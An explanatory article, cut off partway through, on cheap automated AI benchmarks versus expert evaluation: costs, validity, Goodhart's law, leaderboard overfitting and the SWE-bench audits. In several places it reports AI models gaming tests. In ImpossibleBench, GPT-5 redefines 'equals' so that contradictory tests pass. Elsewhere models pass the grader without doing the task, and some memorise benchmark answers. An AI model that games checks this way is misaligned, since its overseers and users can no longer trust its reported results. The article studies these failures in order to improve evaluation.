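# Cheap automated benchmarks and costly expert evaluation of AI

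## Two ways to test an AI system, and what each costs

AI evaluation measures what an artificial intelligence system can do and how well. Most published results come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers, so anyone can compare two systems on the same tasks. The main alternative is expert evaluation, in which people qualified in a field judge the system's work, or people try the system in real use while somebody records what happens. Benchmarks are mostly quick and cheap because a program scores the answers. Expert evaluation is slow and expensive, but it comes closer to showing whether the system would be good at the job, which is what most people want to know.

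The systems tested are mainly language models and agents. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to reply to a request. An agent is a language model that also uses tools and works through a task in many steps. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark for such systems as test data plus a metric. The test data pair each question with the desired answer, and the metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a number. In a test of school arithmetic, for example, a program compares the model's final figure with the stored one, and the score is the percentage of matches.

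Arithmetic is the easy case, since each question has one right answer. Most useful work has many.

### One contract, six graders

Suppose a shopkeeper is about to sign a thirty-page lease and asks a chatbot for a one-page summary. The lease renews for five years unless the tenant gives notice 180 days before it ends. The summary is fluent and almost entirely right, but it gives the notice period as 90 days. A tenant who relies on it could miss the deadline and be bound to the lease for another five years. Which graders would catch the mistake?

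Grading against an answer key is cheapest, but no key can list every good summary of a lease. To use a key, the evaluator (whoever designs or runs the test) has to change the task, and existing contract tests ask for a clause instead of a summary. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented a collection of contracts in which legal experts had marked the passages that a human reviewer ought to look at. *ContractEval* (2025) uses those marks to test whether language models can find the clause relevant to a given legal risk. Such a test would show whether the model can locate the renewal clause, but not whether it can explain the clause to a shopkeeper.

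An evaluator who wants to test an AI system's summaries can have a program count the words and phrases each one shares with a summary written by a person. ROUGE is a widely used score of this type. Writing 90 instead of 180 changes one word in several hundred, so the score hardly changes. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) also criticizes ROUGE because a summary can score well with a wrong date or figure in it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly found such scores inadequate for legal summaries. The method produces false positives, which are wrong answers that the grader accepts. It also produces false negatives, which are right answers that the grader rejects, whenever a correct summary is worded differently from the human-written one.

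Software tests take a little more work to write. In programming, they run the model's code and check that it behaves correctly. For the lease, the evaluator can write small checks that the summary is under a page, names both parties and contains "180 days". The last check catches the mistake, provided the evaluator thought of it beforehand. It also rejects a summary that says "about six months", and accepts one that gives 180 days as the deadline for paying the deposit. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes such graders as fast, cheap and objective, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form.

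A model judge is a second language model that reads the lease and the summary and returns a verdict. It usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria that are often weighted. For example, the correct notice period might earn five points and plain language one. A model judge can accept "about six months" and can catch the 90 days, but it costs more to run than a few lines of code, and its verdict can change from one run to the next. According to El Filali and Bedar, model judges also tend to favour the answer they read first, the longer answer, and answers from their own family of models. Evaluators are therefore supposed to check a model judge against people on a sample of answers. They usually measure the agreement rate, which is how often two graders give the same verdict.

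In public voting, visitors to a website see two summaries and choose the better one, and a large number of such votes produces a ranking. The voters may be unpaid, but somebody has to run the site and attract them. Their votes are good evidence of whether a summary is readable, but much weaker evidence of whether it states the notice period correctly, because few visitors will go through thirty pages of lease to check a number. El Filali and Bedar note that crowds may reward length and assertiveness over accuracy.

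A property lawyer with a rubric will read the thirty pages and catch the 90 days, and may also spot a fault the rubric doesn't mention, such as a personal guarantee missing from the summary. But each summary takes up a professional's time, and two lawyers may still disagree about how much the missing guarantee matters. Anthropic sensibly suggests that a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

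The last and usually most expensive method is a trial in real use. Half of a group of shopkeepers get the AI summary, the other half do what they would have done without it, and the evaluator later checks who understood their lease. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls such trials human uplift studies. Only these trials show whether people read the summary, believe it and act on it. But even a trial can miss the mistake if it lasts three months and the leases run for five years, because it will end before anyone has missed a deadline.

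### The cost formula

Answer keys, software tests and model judges are all automated graders: they score an answer without a person. What that saves depends on the other costs of the test. The total is

C = F + n(r + g)

where F is the cost of building the tasks, n the number of attempts, r the cost of running the model once and g the cost of grading one attempt. A test with 200 tasks and five attempts at each has n = 1,000.

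The figures in the table are invented round numbers. They are based on 1,000 attempts at ten cents each, an automated grader that costs a tenth of a cent per answer, and an expert who costs $100 per answer.

| | Automated grader | Expert grader |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tasks (F) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Running the model (n × r) | $100 | $100 |
| Grading (n × g) | $1 | $100,000 |
| Total for a single user | $50,101 | $150,100 |
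| Cost per user if 500 users share F | $201 | $100,200 |

For a single user, expert grading is the largest item and triples the bill, which is unpleasant but hardly prohibitive. The gap widens once the test is public, because building costs are then spread over everyone who uses the tasks. With 500 users, each one's share of F falls to $100. Expert grading can't be shared this way, because somebody has to read each new system's answers. The expert version then costs each user about 500 times as much as the automated one. On top of the share of F, a developer testing a new version every week for a year would pay about $5,000 with the automated grader and about $5.2 million with the experts.

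Automated testing still needs expert labour, but much of it moves from g into F. Hendrycks and colleagues needed dozens of legal experts to produce the more than 13,000 annotations in their contract collection. The experts did that work once, and a program can reuse their annotations to test every new model.

A test with a low g can still be expensive if r is high. Ten cents is a fair guess at r for a short question, but it is far too low for an agent that works for hours. PaperBench, for example, is a benchmark in which an agent has to replicate 20 research papers. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one full pass cost about $8,000 to run, plus $1,320 for the model judge.

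For ordinary questions, however, cost strongly favors automated grading, and practical advice has followed. In its developer documentation, Anthropic advised avoiding human grading "if possible" and recommended many automatically graded questions over fewer questions graded carefully by people.

### Validity

A cheap benchmark is worth using only if it measures what it is said to measure, a property called construct validity, or validity for short. For example, a test of whether a model can find clauses may be valid for that task but a poor test of "legal skill".

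*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often benchmarks have this problem. The review started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and filled in a questionnaire on each. The questions covered the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks used to test it, the scoring, and the claims drawn from the results.

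Nearly every article had a weakness. About 78% defined the ability they set out to measure, but roughly half of the definitions were contested, "harmlessness" being a typical example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. All the tasks came from easily available data in 12.3% of cases, and some of them did in another 27.0%. Using such data can distort results in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to handle, so a good score is little evidence of how well a model handles large ones.

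Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a small lead is due to luck. About a third (32.4%) included a human baseline, which measures qualified people's performance on the same tasks, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

The scoring methods in use are the ones we would expect from the cost formula. Exact matching against a key appeared in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the sole method in 40.7%. Model judges appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%, while 1.8% relied on human ratings alone. Price cannot be the whole explanation, since exact matching is also easier to reproduce. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate grading can lead evaluators to test abilities that a machine can score instead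 of the ability they cared about. The switch from summarising a lease to finding a clause in it is a small example of this.

These percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that are very important commercially. A poorly justified benchmark might still measure the right thing.

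Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the scores. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different abilities should produce less similar rankings. But tests of supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked models as similarly as tests of the same capability did. Safety benchmarks with the same label often produced only weakly similar rankings. One well-known test of social bias, BBQ-accuracy, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests, so a developer might improve its "bias" score simply by building a model that reasons better. The study left out every benchmark that needs human scoring, so its results are a reason to distrust many cheap tests but do not show that expensive ones do better.

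### Evaluators and optimisers

People evaluate AI systems for different reasons. El Filali and Bedar distinguish between builders checking whether their latest change has broken anything, users choosing between models, and scientists asking how far the field has come. Regulators are now evaluators too, since the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Many of these evaluators have little money. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST says that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose but are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

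The optimiser is whoever or whatever works to raise the score. It may be the developer, a training process that adjusts the model towards higher marks, or the model itself during a test. High scores attract customers and attention, so companies will spend money to get them. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI. A developer that tests its own model and publishes the result is both evaluator and optimiser.

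Contamination, saturation and gaming can each make a benchmark less useful. Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. Some evaluators keep tasks private so that nobody can train on them. Saturation occurs when leading systems all score so high that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that the five best models were too close together to tell apart reliably on 29 of 60 benchmarks, although some of those clusters were well below a perfect score. Gaming means raising a score without a matching rise in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. When the model itself does this, by satisfying the grader without doing the task as intended, it is usually called reward hacking.

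## Why a score that is cheap to compute is easy to game

People gamed measures long before AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law, which most people now quote in a shorter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The short version is too strong if taken literally, since exams remain informative even though pupils study for them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can fail, all of which occur in AI testing.

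The simplest form of Goodhart's law is called regressional. Any imperfect measure reflects luck as well as ability, so choosing the highest score partly selects for good luck. If a laboratory tests ten versions of a model and announces the best result, that figure probably overstates the model's ability.

Extremal failure occurs when a measure that works in the ordinary range stops working outside it. Suppose a judge model's scores for ordinary lease summaries agree with property lawyers' assessments. A developer then trains another model for weeks to raise its scores from that judge, until its summaries no longer resemble any the lawyers checked. The earlier agreement rate doesn't show how accurately the judge scores the new summaries.

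In the causal case, the measure and the goal rise together only because something else raises both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a grader may learn to give long answers higher marks. A developer can then raise the marks by making answers longer without making them more informative.

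In the adversarial case, the evaluator and the developer have different aims. The evaluator wants to know which model is best, while the developer wants to sell one and so might train on the test questions. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter notes that because ordinary software companies want their products to work, they don't bypass their own tests. He thinks AI companies treat benchmarks as marketing, because they have noticed that their valuations rise with good scores and don't fall when academics question those scores.

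The harm from relying on a flawed score depends on how large its errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simple case in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is weak, meaning that high scorers are still better on average, though by less than their scores suggest. If very large errors are common enough, the law is strong, and among the top scorers a higher score goes with a worse result. A bug in a grader could have a similar effect. If 1,000 systems score between 40% and 80% without exploiting the bug, and ten poor systems exploit it to score 100%, those ten take the top ten places.

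### When only part of the work earns a reward

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model jobs in which only some of the work is easy to measure. They start from a dispute about paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the tests. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina went further and gave pupils the answers.

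In the model, a worker divides effort between activities, and more effort on one makes effort on the others harder. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time but not whether the builder takes care, and without care the job is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how to divide it, so the owner can ask for a sensible mix. If the owner adds a bonus for punctuality, every hour of care costs the builder part of the bonus, so the builder puts all the effort into speed and the owner gets a worthless job. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure.

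A developer faces a similar choice. Suppose it has 10 units of effort to divide between *a*, finding clauses in leases, and *b*, explaining them. The benchmark measures only *a*. Customers need both, so the model's true value is √(*ab*).

| Effort on *a* | Effort on *b* | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
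| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Customers who choose by score will buy the worthless model in the last row. In the top half of the table, however, where developers neglect *a*, raising the score also raises the value. Past the even split, the value falls as the score rises, but slowly at first. Raising *a* from 5 to 8 improves the score by 60% and lowers the value by a fifth. A benchmark can therefore be a good guide for years and then become a bad one, even if its questions stay the same.

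The comparison with the builder is imperfect. Nobody can put an AI developer on a fixed wage, because customers and investors will reward high scores whatever the evaluator prefers. Effort on *a* also might not take effort away from *b*. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured activity becomes more attractive when work on it makes the other activity easier. If training a model to find clauses also teaches it to explain them, the benchmark does less harm than the table suggests. The amount of spillover probably varies between pairs of abilities.

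### Luck and the best of ten

Selection can inflate a score even if nobody misdirects any effort. Suppose a model would pass 70% of all possible tasks of some kind, and the benchmark contains 500 of them. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to luck, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02, or about 2 points.

Suppose a developer makes ten equally good variants and publishes the best score. If the errors are independent, that score is expected to be about 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The published score is then about 73%, or 3 points too high. With 100 variants, the excess is about 5 points.

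Variants of one model tend to fail the same tasks, so their errors are not independent and the excess in the winner's score is smaller. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors halves it. The developer can also remove the excess by retesting the winner on new tasks, but this requires a supply of unused tasks, and the developer has little incentive to seek a lower score.

The price of a test limits how many variants a developer can try before picking the best score. At the invented prices used earlier (ten cents to run the model, a tenth of a cent for an automated grade and $100 for an expert's), testing ten variants on 500 tasks costs $505 with the automated grader and $500,500 with the experts. Few developers would pay half a million dollars to gain three points by luck. Expert evaluation is safer here only because developers can't afford to keep repeating it until they get a score they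 like. A single expert evaluation is at least as exposed to luck as an automated one, and often more so because it uses fewer tasks. With 50 tasks, the standard error is 6.5 points, and the best of ten equal variants would score 10 points too high.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, let a few developers test many model variants privately and release only the best.

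### The Ladder

A leaderboard that reports every score exactly can leak the answers even if the organiser keeps them secret. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on the method used by Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions. Kaggle scored each submission on part of the hidden answers and kept the rest for the final ranking. If every answer is yes or no, an attacker can submit many lists of random guesses, keep those that score at least 50%, and combine them by majority vote on each question. On average, the lists that remain match the scored answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. In a simulation with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of them used for the public leaderboard, the combined list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

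The Ladder limits what each submission reveals. It compares a new submission with the same entrant's best so far. If the new one is better by more than a set margin, the entrant sees its score, rounded. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score again. If the margin is one point and the best score is 70%, a submission that scores 72% returns "72%". Submissions that score 70.4%, 69% and 52% all return "70%", so the entrant can't tell which of them were slightly lucky.

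With *k* submissions and *n* hidden answers, the attack can distort exact scores by an amount that grows with √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder limits the error to an amount proportional to the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies √*k* by ten but only triples log *k*.

The Ladder would make little difference to honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Entrants in that competition had done little overfitting, or tuning a system to the quirks of the test. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is often mild because people who use a test only to check whether their latest version clearly beats their previous best are unknowingly following the Ladder.

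*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden answers this method needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. The method also works only if the organiser does the scoring, because a developer who has downloaded both the questions and the answer key can run the test itself as often as it likes.

### Four routes to a higher score

An optimiser can raise a score without the ability behind it by four main routes:

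1. It can train on the answers, deliberately or by accident. A milder form is to train on close imitations. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, report a suspicion that developers do this for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Answers can also reach a model during the test. Reiter cites research in which some models' scores fell by 15% after the researchers blocked a website that held some of the test data.
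2. It can choose among variants, as in the calculation above. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.
3. It can train against the grader. The training process asks the grader, or a copy of it, to mark huge numbers of answers and adjusts the model towards whatever earns high marks. The model then learns the grader's mistakes along with its good sense, as with answer length.
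4. It can exploit the scoring program. Reiter describes ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with contradictory tests that only a cheat can pass. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases. One trick that models used was to redefine "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

A low price per grade matters most for choosing among variants and for training against the grader, because both need many grades. Marking 100,000 answers during training would cost $100 at the automated price and $10 million at the expert price. The other two routes depend on the fixed rule that makes the low price possible more than on the price itself. Anyone can memorise a fixed answer key once it is published, however expensive the benchmark, and a scoring program checks only what its author thought of.

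Experts can be fooled too. A model could learn to write summaries that impress lawyers and mislead tenants, but each expert rating it learned from would cost $100.

### Developers and evaluators as players

Several papers from 2026 treat benchmarking as a game in the economic sense, a situation in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by Chen and colleagues in which the evaluator moves first by fixing the test procedure. Developers then decide how much to invest in improvements that help only on that test.

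Gordienko and colleagues compare a benchmark to an election in which each dataset is a voter and each model a candidate, so a developer training on a dataset resembles a candidate bribing a voter. They calculate how many datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that training on a dataset is enough to come top on it. Finding the smallest such set of datasets can be computationally very hard in the worst case, but that gives little protection to any particular benchmark.

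Without paying for new questions, an evaluator can make a benchmark much more laborious to game by changing how it combines the results. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 tasks, and the leaderboard in the study ranked 4,507 models on them. If the evaluator averages the scores, the median model needs to train on 13 tasks to come first. If the evaluator instead counts how often a model beats each rival, the median model needs to train on 22. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the figures are 16 and 44.5 subjects. A huge gain on one task can pull up a model's average, but it counts as at most one win over each rival.

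*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models how developers divide money between abilities such as coding and mathematics to beat their rivals as often as possible. They gain nothing from an ability to which the evaluator gives no weight, which is the same problem as the builder's. But a shared leaderboard need not make all AI models alike. In one of the paper's examples, each of two developers is four times as productive as the other in a different ability, and each invests only in the ability where it is stronger.

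Raman and colleagues also examined data from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and found that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, while keeping some of their particular strengths. That fits with developers trying to climb the leaderboard, but it would also happen if catching up were easier than leading.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates developers who invest in the wrong mix of capabilities because they follow 13 benchmarks that overvalue reasoning and coding relative to what consumers need. The simulation's designers chose those weights, based on 2023 benchmarks, so the result is better read as an illustration of the multitask problem than as evidence for it. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) analyzes how an evaluator should weight questions if developers will respond to the weights. In its model, the loss to users depends on how far each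 question departs from what they value, how hard it is to improve on each question relative to the others, and how noisy the results are. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning by treating the AI system itself as the worker.

Developers may also try to influence the test, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) includes this in its model. Their incentive grows with the stakes attached to the score. Branford and Kraft cite FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, as an example of a compromised relationship. OpenAI paid for its creation, and both sides kept this secret until OpenAI released its o3 model, which it had advertised with a FrontierMath result. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders had no good way to check whether OpenAI broke that promise or shaped the questions, though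 this doesn't show that it did either.

Evaluators have a harder job than developers in all these cases. Lambert (2026) points out in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that although raising scores is expensive, how to do it is much clearer than how to build a meaningful benchmark.

### Why benchmarks worked anyway

ImageNet held up better than the theory alone would predict. The benchmark tests whether a program can name what is in a photograph, and researchers tuned their models to the same published images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how much this had affected the results. They collected 10,000 new photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the original source, and paid crowd workers to label them under the original instructions. Every model's accuracy was lower on the new photographs,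 by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model's fell from 83% to 72%.

The pattern of these losses doesn't fit gaming. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had been tuned the most, but they tended to lose slightly less. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new one, and with 1.7 points for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures that the team also rebuilt. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were a little harder. When they used only the easiest candidate photographs, they could recover the original scores almost exactly.

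The order of the models hardly changed. It was least stable at the top, which is the part companies advertise. The model that had been first came third and the one that had been fourth came first, though both scored 72.2%.

Moritz Hardt, co-author of the Ladder, uses results like these in a broader defence of benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces his new book on the subject and quotes him describing benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the usual criticisms, including gaming, but argues that competition on benchmarks still drove the field forward. He argues that the ranking of models carries over from one dataset to another, though their scores do not. For example,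 researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

A stable ranking is enough for a researcher deciding which of two designs to develop, but it doesn't help a buyer who needs to know whether the program will be right 83% or 72% of the time. Hardt also concedes that the success of benchmarks is "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

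### What changes with language models

Hardt doesn't think the ImageNet result carries over to language models without additional measures. Developers now train on vast amounts of web text, and an outside evaluator can't tell how much of that text prepares a model for a given test. A worse model may score higher because it trained on more of this material.

*Training on the Test Task* (2024) found signs of such cramming. Newer models seemed to have an unfair advantage over older ones on MMLU, but not on HellaSwag or ARC (which is unrelated to ARC-AGI). When the researchers rewrote HellaSwag and ARC as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, the advantage appeared there too. The newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests in general, rather than memorising particular answers. Searching the training data for copied test questions would not reveal this.

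*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) reports that benchmarks rank language models differently even when they are supposed to test similar skills. The rankings agree more when every model gets the same practice material before the test. *Training on the Test Task* made a similar correction, and some model families that had looked markedly better lost their lead.

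Hardt notes that when popular leaderboards combine many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones. Gordienko and colleagues found that counting wins against rivals was the hardest ranking rule to game by training, but it has this weakness because each model's result depends on which other models are on the list. A developer might be able to help its best model by entering some weak ones.

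The extent of deliberate gaming is still uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for it by estimating each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks that developers seemed to have optimised for and once from benchmarks they seemed not to have. The two estimates differed by little more than they would have with a random split. That is some evidence against heavy gaming of a few favourite benchmarks, although the method could miss gaming that raises scores equally in both groups.

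Equal practice makes testing more expensive because the evaluator has to train each model first, which is impossible when the developer doesn't allow outsiders to train the model. It also doesn't measure how a model performs as released. A shopkeeper with a lease to sign will use the chatbot as sold, including any preparation it had for the test. In the 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as they come remains useful for judging whether they are ready for deployment.

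## Software repair: passing tests against maintainers' approval

Software should suit cheap automated testing better than leases do, because a program can run the code and check whether it works. SWE-bench uses this advantage and became the standard test of AI coding ability. OpenAI has audited its tasks twice, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared the results of such tests with human reviewers' verdicts.

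### How a task works

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, mostly on the website GitHub. Users post issues to report bugs or request new features. Anyone with a solution can submit a pull request, which contains a proposed change to the code, called a patch, and often new tests to show that it works. The project's maintainers review the pull request and, if they are satisfied, merge it into the code.

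Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark in *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix. The 2,294 fixes for which at least one test failed before and passed after became the tasks.

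One of them comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user reported that a function called kernS crashed on the expression 2x/(x − 1). An attempt at the task goes like this:

1. The model receives the user's report and a copy of SymPy as it stood just before the historical fix.
2. It edits the code without seeing the tests that will grade it.
3. The scoring program runs the tests that came with the historical fix. They include a check that kernS now gives the right answer for 2x/(x − 1).
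4. The program also runs older tests that passed both before and after the fix, in case the patch has broken something else.
5. The model scores a point only if every test passes.

Tests grade each patch, so nobody has to read it. Building the benchmark also took less work because contributors to the 12 projects had already written the reports, fixes and tests for their own purposes. The tasks were hard. The average codebase had 438,000 lines, and the human fix changed about 33 of them. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

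### Screening by hand

A test written for one fix may reject another. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that the program ignores an option called "copy". A model might reasonably make the option work. But the developers had decided to phase the option out, so a fix passes the test only if it adds a warning saying so. The warning must use the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion that the model can't read.

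OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt, made with the benchmark's creators, to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench. Ninety-three Python developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task separately, and OpenAI dropped a task if any of them found a serious fault. The developers objected to unclear reports in 38.3% of the tasks and to tests that might fail a valid solution in 61.1%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and picked 500 from the rest.

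GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. The original scores apparently understated the models' ability because some of the tasks were close to impossible.

### Wrong patches that pass

The 2024 screening mainly looked for tests that reject good patches. Tests can also accept bad patches, which researchers knew long before language models wrote code. Automated repair programs are more than a decade old, and specialists call a patch that passes the tests "plausible" rather than correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early study in which plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Searching more candidates could make a repair program's results worse,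 because the program would stop at a wrong patch before it reached a correct one.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three AI tools that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human fix changed. When they also ran the project's other test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then used a language model to write tests that would show differences in behavior between the AI's patch and the human fix, and found such differences for 29.6% of the patches.

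A patch can behave differently from the human fix and still be right, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 differing patches by hand. They were certain that 22 were wrong. Wu and colleagues report that four were correct and the other 51 remained uncertain, even though the inspectors had the bug report, the human fix and a test that showed where the two patches differed. Extrapolating from the certain errors, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong and that this inflates the tools' scores by about 6 points. The inflation is larger if some of the uncertain patches are also wrong.

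One of the wrong patches dealt with points in SymPy's geometry module. With a certain setting switched off, users who tried to create ordinary points got an error that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. The human fix repaired the faulty check, while the AI's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off. That removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, and none of the benchmark's tests included such a point. Wang and colleagues had to read the definitions of two other functions to be sure the patch was wrong.

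### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Between 2024 and early 2026, developers reported SWE-bench Verified scores in most major model launches. The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

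The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had tests so narrow that they accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which isn't mentioned in the task description, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.

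Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide. In one SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three bugs in the same function and its tests covered all three, but the description given to the model mentioned only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

Three developers had approved each of these 82 tasks in 2024. The later reviewers had an advantage because they knew that a strong model kept failing the tasks and could look for the reason. Even so, the first screening was expensive and careful, and it missed flaws in at least 16.4% of the set.

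If no model could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% the best model had reached. But some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the gain of the previous six months. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a new parameter called "edit_only", which the report doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

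OpenAI then tested for memorisation directly. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the answer and 15 turns to elicit information about the task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Another model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer. All three models tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini produced the fix for one task from little more than its identification number. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks each model had memorised, so the effect on scores is hard to estimate.

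OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended using SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, until something better was available.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, was designed to prevent both problems. It has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. Deng and colleagues hoped these licences would discourage companies from training on the code. They kept another 858 tasks private, along with 276 based on code bought from startups.

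People rewrote each task description to avoid rejecting good patches, adding a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests call. Reviewers removed irrelevant or overly broad tests. The tasks were also larger, and the human fixes averaged 107 lines across four files.

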